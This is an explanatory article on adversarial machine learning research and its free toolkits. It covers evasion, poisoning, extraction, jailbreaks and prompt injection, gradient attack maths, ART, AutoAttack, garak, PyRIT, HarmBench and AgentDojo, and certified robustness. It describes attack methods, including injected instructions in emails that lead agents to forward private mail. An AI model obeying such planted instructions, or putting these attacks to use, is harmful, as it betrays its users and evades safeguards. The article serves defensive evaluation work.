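# Whether adversarial machine learning research makes deployed models harder to attack, and the toolkits built for it

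## What adversarial machine learning studies and what "harder to attack" means

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Spam filters, face recognition systems and chatbots are all built this way. This leaves openings that ordinary software doesn't have. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, give the finished model an input it gets wrong, or use its answers to many queries to work out what the training data contained. Stolen passwords and unpatched servers belong to ordinary computer security, though they may well be the easier way into an AI product.

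Researchers posted more than 11,354 preprints on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, roughly three thousand a year, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That count doesn't show how much of the work has reached the models people use. Judging that requires knowing what the attacks are and what would count as making them harder.

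### From spam filters to language models

Spam detectors were among the first security products to use machine learning and so, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to be attacked. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review, dates the founding work to 2004, when researchers built the first adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err) against linear spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so a spammer who learns which words count as innocent can add them to a message until the total drops below the threshold. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, credit this "good word" attack to Lowd and Meek.

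Attackers could also target the training data. SpamBayes, a widely studied spam filter, scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In 2011 Huang and colleagues described an attack in which the attacker sends the victim messages containing a dictionary's worth of words. Once the filter has trained on those messages as spam, it treats every word in the dictionary as more likely to indicate spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder.

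The field became famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues examined deep neural networks, the many-layered models that had recently come to dominate image recognition. They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. The search worked on every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.65% of the brightness range.

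Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes found by search. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while a searched-for change about one-sixteenth that size reduced it to zero. The examples also transferred from one network to another. Of those that Szegedy and colleagues built against a network with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a network with two layers of 100, though only 6.6% transferred in the other direction. Random noise somewhat larger than the searched-for changes caused no errors in either network. Transfer matters in practice because attackers can prepare an attack on their own model and then try it on somebody else's.

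Many later papers treat 2014 as the year the field began. *Wild Patterns* calls this a misconception and points to a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, among other evidence. The date matters for more than credit, because the spam researchers started from real opponents with goals, while the image researchers started from an odd property of neural networks. In much of the work that followed, the "attacker" is a mathematical convenience. It is hard to judge what the field has achieved, in large part because it is unclear whether results about such an attacker apply to real ones.

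Language models changed the attacks again. A user can type anything into a chatbot, so an attack no longer has to be a small change to a harmless input. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model also receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. Someone who controls a web page or an email that the model will process can therefore put instructions there. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands typed into a form.

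### The attack families

NIST's taxonomy has become the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues wrote a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2019. A new series replaced it in 2023, and the latest final edition is the 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues. The guide separates predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative ones, which output text, images or other content. It then sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to break a system's availability (it works for its users), integrity (its outputs serve their intended purpose) or privacy (it doesn't leak information). For generative systems, it adds misuse. Each class of attack has an identifier, so a security team can refer to evasion as NISTAML.022.

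In **evasion**, the attacker alters the input to a trained model without changing the model, as the spammers did by adding good words and Szegedy's group did by changing pixels. The change can also be physical. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else.

**Poisoning** happens during training. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an availability attack because it makes the whole filter useless. Targeted poisoning affects a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of an image, and later presents that trigger. Generative models are more exposed to poisoning because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

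In **model extraction**, an attacker copies a model behind a paid service by sending it queries and using the answers to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack. It is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can study it at leisure.

**Privacy attacks** use the model's answers to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the record itself. Language models given the right opening words sometimes reproduce memorised text, including phone numbers and email addresses.

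**Misuse** has no counterpart among predictive systems. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get the forbidden answer anyway. The attacker in prompt injection (which NIST calls "indirect prompt injection") is instead a third party who plants instructions in material the model will process, and the user is often the victim. An injection can serve almost any goal, from garbling a summary to forwarding private emails.

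The classification is still changing. On 9 November 2026, Hamin (2026) and four others who co-wrote the 2025 guide published a draft successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions through software tools, and includes a new index of attacks on them. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", which could make the older literature harder to search. The focus on agents makes sense because a hijacked agent can run code or send files, while a hijacked chatbot can only produce bad text.

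### Threat models

Nobody can defend a model against everything, so a security claim needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. IEEE's overview *Adversarial Machine Learning* holds that a robustness claim without a threat model has no meaningful interpretation. That seems right, because "This classifier resists 90% of attacks" could describe a strong defence or a weak set of attacks.

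Attackers are usually classified by how much they know about the model. White-box attackers have full access to its internals, black-box attackers see only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is often unrealistic for a commercial service, but researchers assume it because they want to study the worst case and because secrecy is unreliable when weights leak, copies exist and attacks developed on one model can work on another. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers do have white-box access.

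Black-box attackers have to query the model to work out how to change an input. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, and an attacker can use small changes in the score to estimate which way to push the input. Others return only the label, so the attacker has to trace the boundary between one answer and another by trial and error. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to evade a classifier. Tekeste and colleagues count limits on queries and computing power as part of the threat model.

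A threat model usually limits how much an attacker can change an input by setting a perturbation budget, written ε. For images, the most common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε (the max norm, or ℓ∞). Another rule limits the overall size of the change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others do not change. The budget is a rough substitute for "a change that people would not notice". For example, an attacker who alters malware does not need to keep the file looking similar, but the malware must still run. For jailbreaks, there is often no original input to measure a distance from, so this kind of budget does not apply.

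### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

Finding a damaging change within a max-norm budget can take very little computation. The classic technique is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is easiest to follow on a linear classifier.

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and gets a score:

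s = w·x + b

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01, and let ε be 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale that digital images use. To push a cat's score down as far as the budget allows, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. One such change moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push in the same direction, so for n inputs with mean absolute weight m the total is

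ε × m × n = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the score is the log-odds of "cat", as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 changes the answer for any picture the model labelled "cat" with a probability below about 72%. Random noise of the same size, with each sign set by a coin toss, mostly cancels out. With weights of equal size, it would typically move the score by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less. This is why a model can classify a picture correctly despite heavy random noise but misclassify it after a change too small to see.

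The method is exact for a linear model, because no other change within the limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%. That limit allows large changes, but people can still read the digits.

A deep network has no single list of weights to consult. It does have a gradient, which gives, for each input, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the model's loss, the measure of how wrong its answer is. Training software computes gradients all the time. The attack takes the sign of each entry and moves every input by ε accordingly:

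x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The attack takes about as much computation as a single training step on one picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and got an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 (on rescaled pixels).

They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, an account that *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against it by tracing how networks behave along the line from an ordinary input to its adversarial version. If the linear account held, both inputs should lie in one region where the network acts as a linear function. Instead, they lay in different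 regions, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The original explanation of why the attack works on deep networks is therefore at best incomplete.

The bending suggests an obvious improvement. A gradient describes the network only near the point where one measures it, and a full step of ε may overshoot into territory where the gradient points elsewhere. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard test, takes a smaller step, measures the gradient again and repeats. After each step it projects the result back inside the budget: any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value returns to the limit. With a step size α smaller than ε, one round is

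xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

On the linear classifier above, repeating the step gains nothing because the gradient's signs never change. Four steps of 2/255 produce the same picture as one step of 8/255, and the score moves by the same 0.96. On a deep network, repeated steps usually find adversarial examples that a single step misses. A network can therefore look robust against the fast gradient sign method but fail against projected gradient descent, even when both attacks have the same perturbation budget and the same access to the model.

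### Three meanings of "harder to attack"

Calling a model harder to attack may mean that **no attack exists** within a stated budget. This claim covers every permitted change. The small image above, with eight brightness steps allowed either way, has around 10^3,780 altered versions, far too many to test. One successful attack refutes the claim, and only a mathematical proof can establish it. Cryptographers can sometimes prove security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues say that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and that results showing the limits of common defences have begun to appear. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

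More often the claim is that **the best known attack has a lower success rate**. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under attack, or attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Both figures depend on how hard the attacker tried. Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack within the same budget can only lower it. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the attack was static, fixed before the defence existed, or adaptive, designed against that defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. They also warn that current tests of language models may miss attacks that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

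The last meaning is that **an attack takes more time, skill, money or queries**. People judge locks and safes this way, and it may be the meaning that matters most for a product in use. A developer can make attacks take more effort without changing the model, by capping queries or closing the accounts of users who keep probing. The effort an attack takes and its success rate can also change independently. Suppose a new defence cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 10%. If retrying takes almost no effort and each try is independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 90% chance in 22. A defence that every expert eventually breaks may still be worth having if it raises the time needed from ten minutes to a week, because most would-be attackers are not experts with a week to spare.

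Proofs can show that no attack exists, but only within their stated budget and assumptions. Benchmark experiments estimate how often the best known attack succeeds, and repeated attacks on published defences correct those estimates. The hours, queries or dollars testers needed against a real product are useful evidence of how much effort and money an attack takes. Surveys of practitioners and records of real attacks give some idea of how much attackers choose to put in, though only for attacks that somebody noticed.

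## The free toolkits and how they are used

Projected gradient descent takes only a few lines of code, but it is easy to get wrong. Testers also need more than one attack, and results that other people can compare with their own. Researchers and companies have released free software for this since 2016. The table lists ten of the best-known tools. Their licences let anyone, including attackers, use and change the code.

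| Tool | Maker | First release | Licence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and others; now a University of Toronto lab | 2016 | MIT | Evasion attacks, some defences |
| Foolbox | Bethge lab, University of Tübingen | 2017 | MIT | Evasion attacks |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM; now under the Linux Foundation | 2018 | MIT | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks, with defences |
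| TextAttack | University of Virginia | 2019 | MIT | Attacks on text classifiers and translation models |
| AutoAttack | Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, Tübingen | 2020 | MIT | A fixed set of four evasion attacks |
| RobustBench | Croce, Hein and colleagues | 2020 | MIT for the code; models vary | Leaderboards and downloadable image classifiers |
| garak | Leon Derczynski; now NVIDIA | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Scans of language models |
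| PyRIT | Microsoft | 2024 | MIT | Automated attack conversations with language models |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and university researchers | 2024 | MIT | Jailbreak benchmark |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | 2024 | MIT | Prompt injection benchmark for agents |

### Attack libraries

CleverHans is the oldest of the toolkits. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method two years earlier, ran the project from OpenAI with two researchers at Pennsylvania State University, according to the CleverHans documentation for version 1.0.0. The library supplies reference implementations so that two labs reporting results for the fast gradient sign method have run the same code. Its developers also ask users to report the release, the attack and every setting.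 Their example, reproduced in the *CleverHans* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, reports an accuracy of 71.3% under the fast gradient method at a max-norm ε of 0.3. Without those details, a reader couldn't tell that the figure came from a weak, single-step attack.

Most tests set a budget for how much each picture may be changed and count the model's errors. Foolbox instead looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each picture, which Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) thought made results more comparable. Robust accuracy at a budget ε can be calculated from these results as the share of pictures whose smallest damaging change is larger than ε. An attack may miss the smallest change, so a poor search makes the model look more robust on either measure.

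Attacks on text need a different design from attacks on images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has worked, for instance whether the model now labels a positive film review as negative. A transformation generates possible edits, such as synonyms or typos. Constraints rule out edits that alter the text too much, and a search method chooses which edits to try. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks this way. The project's page on PyPI, Python's public package index, currently lists 21.

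The constraints strongly affect how often an attack succeeds. When the TextAttack team examined two leading synonym attacks, they found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors and many changed the meaning. The team then used human judgements to tighten the constraints so that changes better preserved grammar and meaning, and the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Most of the apparent vulnerability had come from counting bad paraphrases as successful attacks. The team now advises against comparing the ready-made attacks with each other, because each paper set its constraints differently.

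Maintenance varies between the toolkits. TextAttack had a new release in August 2026, although its makers still call it "alpha" software. The newest Foolbox release on PyPI is 3.3.4, from March 2024, and its developers list PyTorch 1.10.1, a version from 2021, as the one they test against. CleverHans had gone a year without a code change when Ecosyste.ms took its figures, around 2025. Getting old attack code to run on a new model can take real work, even though the mathematics is still valid.

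### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released ART in April 2018. In the company's announcement, Muppidi (2018) argued that security teams and developers could only get ahead of the threat by working together. ART soon received public money through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2021) describes ART as a platform that academics had built for each other. GARD set out to turn it into "a definitive standard for users", and added datasets and evaluation methods. It also used ART's attacks in Armory, a separate testbed for repeating evaluations under controlled conditions.

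IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm in mid-2020. The foundation promoted it to its highest project level in December 2021, when it had 343 contributors on GitHub, according to LF AI & Data. An IBM researcher still led the project. Microsoft built its security testing tool, Counterfit, partly on ART, and IBM made a hardened version called HEART for the US Defense Department. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes HEART as aimed at uses such as drones and surveillance.

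ART covers four classes of threat: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (its name for privacy attacks). One class of attack can help with another. For example, an extracted copy of a model could leak more private information about the training data, according to a slide deck from LF AI (2020). ART has no class for misuse, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, which other tools cover.

The central piece of engineering is the wrapper. Models come from different frameworks (PyTorch and TensorFlow are the most common), and each framework has its own commands for getting an answer or a gradient. Without a common layer, programmers would have to write every attack again for every framework. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, solved this with a standard "classifier" object that has the same few functions whatever lies underneath:

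- give the model's prediction for an input;
- give the gradient of the loss, or of a chosen class score, with respect to the input;
- train the model on supplied data;
- return the activity of an internal layer.

Attacks call these functions instead of calling the framework directly. Version 0.4.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had ten evasion attacks and supported four frameworks, so it needed ten attacks and four wrappers where it might otherwise have needed forty separate programs. The toolbox's current documentation lists 56 evasion entries, though some are the same attack rewritten for a particular framework.

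Defences also attach to the wrapper. A user can have it clean every input before it reaches the model, for example by reducing the number of colours in an image, and any attack then runs against the model and its defence together. Other defences use the wrapper's training function to retrain the model on attacked inputs, or examine the model's internal activity for signs of poisoned data. For a service that returns only answers, ART has a black-box wrapper, which limits the tester to attacks that don't need gradients.

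ART looks lightly maintained in 2026. In June, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, still listed version 1.20.1 from July 2025 as the latest release, and OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* dated the last code change to December 2025. The toolbox also has a vulnerability, described in NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. In every version up to 1.20.1, one component loads model files unsafely, so a tampered file can run an attacker's code on the tester's system. This is an ordinary software bug rather than an adversarial attack on a model, but it is serious in a tool whose users load other people's models.

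### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to measure a trained classifier's robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8/255, using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that were not in its training data.

She starts by wrapping the model. The wrapper needs the number of classes and whether the model outputs raw scores or probabilities. It also needs the range of the pixel values and any rescaling the model's inputs require, so that the attack changes real pixels by the intended amount. She then runs the unaltered pictures through the wrapper. The model gets 900 right, so its clean accuracy is 90%.

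Next she chooses an attack, say projected gradient descent with 100 steps of 2/255. Each picture needs one gradient per step, so the whole set takes 100,000 gradient calculations, which a graphics processor can do in minutes for a small model. She then runs the resulting 1,000 altered pictures through the model. It gets 500 right, so its robust accuracy under this attack is 50%.

The same run gives an attack success rate of 50% or 44%, depending on whether she counts the 100 pictures the model got wrong without the attack, and papers calculate the rate both ways.

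Now she has to find out whether the attack was working. One good check is to raise the budget until a working attack would be certain to succeed. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same plain grey. No classifier can tell identical grey squares apart, so with ten equally common classes, none can score above 10%. If the model still scores 30%, the attack is at fault. Foolbox's introductory example runs one attack at eight budgets from 0 to 1, so this check takes almost no extra work.

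The mistake may be as simple as a wrong unit. If the pictures use the 0–255 scale and the tester enters 8/255 as the budget, the attack can change each pixel by only about a thirtieth of one brightness step. The software runs normally and reports robust accuracy of about 90%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years, the people who invented a defence usually also chose the step size, number of steps and loss function of the attack used to test it, and they had little reason to keep tuning an attack that was failing. With AutoAttack, the user supplies a model, some labelled inputs, a norm and a maximum perturbation size, and the software runs four attacks with fixed settings.

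Two of the four are versions of **Auto-PGD**, which is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and checks at set iterations whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far. One version raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, but this can fail because of the scale of the classifier's scores. If the scores for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, the top class gets a probability of about 98%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every label the same, but the probability of the top class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero and the attack stops moving, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

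The other version of Auto-PGD therefore uses a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the classifier above, this gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication by 100. The attack raises this value, and once it passes zero, the model has made an error. AutoAttack's standard setting uses a variant of this loss that targets particular wrong classes in turn.

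**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the nearest point where the model's answer changes, as Foolbox's attacks do, and succeeds if that point is within the budget. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that worsen the model's score, for up to 5,000 queries. It is meant to catch gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

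A picture counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. If one attack misses a weakness, another can still find it, so the set doesn't need tuning. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

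RobustBench turned the procedure into a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and budgets, such as CIFAR-10 at a max norm of 8/255. To be listed, a model must have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation procedure during inference. A model that breaks any of these rules can defeat a fixed set of attacks without being robust, or make the test extremely slow. The maintainers also mark entries where AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, and if someone finds an attack that reduces a listed model's accuracy under attack further, they replace the old figure with the lower one.

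The rules make the ranking more trustworthy by limiting what it covers. Each place on the leaderboard is evidence only about a deterministic image classifier under one budget. AutoAttack is also a static attack, fixed years before many of the models it now tests were built. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

RobustBench's most useful product may be its collection of more than a hundred downloadable models, each of which can be loaded with one short command. A researcher with a new attack can immediately test it on the strongest published models, and a company can use one of them as a starting point. Before the collection existed, checking a robustness claim often meant asking for the weights by email or retraining the model from the paper's description. The leaderboard was still accepting new entries in 2024. AutoAttack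 has changed little since its first years, which is not a serious drawback for a tool used to measure robustness.

### Test kits for language models

A chatbot's output has no single correct label, so a toolkit for testing one needs a way to judge the replies as well as a supply of attacks. Most of these tools automate red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

garak works like the port scanners that network administrators use: point it at a model and it tries a long list of known problems. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes probes for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, misinformation and other weaknesses. Some probes are fixed texts, and others adapt to the model's replies. Detectors then mark each reply as a pass or a failure. A release came out in February 2026, according to AppSec Santa, a trade site. A scan of this kind is good at showing that a known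 hole is open. A clean result is weaker evidence, since a developer may have trained the model on the same public probes.

PyRIT is a set of components for building attacks that run over several turns. One language model writes a message to the target, a scorer evaluates the reply, and the attacking model uses the result to write its next message. Converters can reword or re-encode a message before it reaches the target. Microsoft's red team wrote the first version for its work on the company's products, and the company was still adding to it in 2025. Users choose the goals and scorers, so two teams that both report "a PyRIT test" may have run very different tests.

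HarmBench is a fixed benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. Its first edition ran 18 attack methods against 33 language models and defences, using 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour and a trained classifier that decides whether a reply carries out the behaviour. Many earlier papers had counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply was nonsense. The benchmark has changed little since 2024, which keeps old scores comparable but also gives developers time to train their models against the listed behaviours.

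AgentDojo tests prompt injection. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a chat workspace and a travel agency, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. In 629 test cases, the emails or web pages that the agent has to read contain an attacker's instructions. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated bank or mailbox to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. This is more reliable than having a model judge the text, because the code can check directly whether, for example, money left the account. Researchers can also add their own attacks, which matters because a defence that stops the supplied injections may still fail against one designed to defeat it. AgentDojo was still receiving updates in 2025.

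### When the test is at fault

Attack code has bugs like any other code, and they make the defence being tested look stronger than it is, whereas a bug in the defence itself usually lowers its score.

The libraries' release notes list several such bugs. In ART, a tool for feeding in PyTorch data returned the first batch of pictures every time, so an evaluation could test the same few pictures repeatedly while appearing to cover the whole dataset. Version 1.4.3 fixed this, according to Safety's package security page, *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists a similar fix in Foolbox 2.4.0, which corrected gradients for PyTorch models. The error had affected the DeepFool attack whenever it processed more than one picture at a time.

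*AttackBench* (2024), by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, tested more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack had the same limit on how many times it could query the model or compute gradients. The researchers scored each one by how close it came to the smallest input change with which any attack had fooled the model. Only a handful were consistently near the top. Implementation problems kept many others from finding better solutions and some from running at all. So "we tested with a standard attack from a public library" is less informative than it seems.

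Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues worked on catching such failures as they happen. Their *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022) gives six automatic checks on an attack's progress:

- The gradients are missing or zero.
- The model's output changes randomly from one run to the next.
- The attack succeeded at some intermediate step, but the code returned a later, unsuccessful version of the picture.
- The loss was still improving when the attack ran out of steps.
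- The attack fooled the stand-in model it used for gradients but not the real target.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

The third check detects attacks that find an adversarial example and then discard it. The researchers found this flaw in many popular implementations. The fix is to keep the best image found so far, which takes a line or two of code. Each of the other checks also points to a repair, such as more steps or a different loss, and the researchers showed on more than 15 models that making these repairs improves evaluations. An attack can pass all six checks and still be weak.

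### Attempts to automate the tester

If silent failures follow patterns, software might be able to look for them before anyone relies on a score. Auto-ART, which Talluri released in April 2026, tries to do this. It includes more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, screens each model for warning signs, attacks it under several norms and reports both the worst and average results. It also matches the results to regulations and standards, including the EU's AI Act.

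The testing under several norms is the most convincing part. A real attacker has no reason to keep to the norm the developer trained against. Talluri took ten RobustBench models trained to resist max-norm changes and attacked them under other norms as well. Robust accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average across the norms, and by 23.5 points under the worst one. The models were weakest under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes. This fits earlier work Talluri cites, in which the worst of nine attack types pushed 16 models below random guessing.

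The screening is less convincing. One part measures how well the model separates the classes in its last hidden layer, without running any attack. If the centres of the classes are 10 units apart on average and their members lie 3 units from their own centre, the score is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. By Talluri's published figures, these scores put 42 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models in the same order as AutoAttack. But RobustBench's leading models have all had adversarial training. An ordinary network, which has almost no robust accuracy, can also separate its classes cleanly, and the experiment doesn't show that the score would flag such a network. Talluri also set the score's thresholds using the same ten models.

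The other part is meant to detect gradient masking. It averages the size of the loss gradient and raises an alarm when the average is above 0.1. This looks backwards for the most familiar kind of masking, because the classifier with its scores multiplied by 100 has gradients of zero and would pass. Auto-ART has two further signals, but its combined rule needs two of the three to fire. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, or 11 of 12 known cases, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on those same 12. The two leaderboard models that set off the alarm were the two least robust of the ten.

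A smaller problem is that the summary presents the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2 points. The tests also cover only CIFAR-10, and the thresholds may not carry over to other data, as Talluri acknowledges. At present, Auto-ART is stronger evidence that people want automatic checks than that the checks work.

A more ambitious idea is to automate adaptive attacks, and Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark for this in 2025. According to Talluri's summary, the language model agent that did best on defences simplified into exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of defences in researchers' original code. Another model broke 54% and 21%. Messy code protected some of these defences more than their mathematics did. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are probably far too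 low for today's agents.

### What a toolkit can do for a deployed model

A company can use these tools to measure how well a model resists attack before release, compare two versions under the same attacks, and rerun the tests after each update to catch known weaknesses that return. It can also use them to retrain the model. ART includes several forms of adversarial training, and because the wrapper has a training function, the software can attack the model and train it on the results in one loop. This changes the model itself and is the most direct way this research can make a model harder to attack.

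The tests cover the model but usually not the product around it. A photo service may compress uploads, limit queries and send doubtful cases to a person. These measures affect how hard the service is to attack, but a robust accuracy figure doesn't reflect them unless the tester includes them in the test. GARD tried to narrow this gap between testing and deployment with scenario-based tests and APRICOT, a dataset of physical patches meant to fool object detectors.

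No toolkit can supply a reliable defence. ART's list of defences includes thermometer encoding, JPEG compression and PixelDefend, all from a generation of methods that researchers broke in 2018. They are useful for reproducing old experiments, but a developer who assumes they still work will be misled. DARPA's page for *GARD*, the programme that helped pay for ART, describes current defences as highly specific and effective only against particular attacks.

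Much therefore depends on who runs the software. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said that trust in a system often comes from knowing that "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested it. The programme released the tools and data, along with "test dummies" from Google researchers. These are defences built on common ideas and already known to be broken, so that people can practise finding the flaws.

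## What mathematical proofs establish about robustness

A proof of certified robustness covers every change within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. Each proof applies to one model, one input and one budget, so researchers summarise many of them as certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's true robustness, and the robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound. Other theorems set limits on how robust any model can be, but they depend much more heavily on their assumptions.

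### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing one. To label a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original (base) classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The first guarantee for this method came from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a model reveals about its training data, but was looser than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

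Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16.

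The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the original, with 90% of the cloud labelled "cat". The tester knows nothing else about the base classifier, so the proof has to cover the worst possible arrangement of the other 10%. Against an attacker who shifts the picture in some direction, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with everything beyond it labelled "dog". The boundary has to be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64, to cut off 10% of the cloud. The cloud moves with the picture, and the "cat" share falls to 50% only when the centre reaches the boundary. A base classifier with exactly this boundary would change its answer just past 0.64, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

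A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each value by about three brightness steps. The usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, so neither of the two radii above fully covers that budget.

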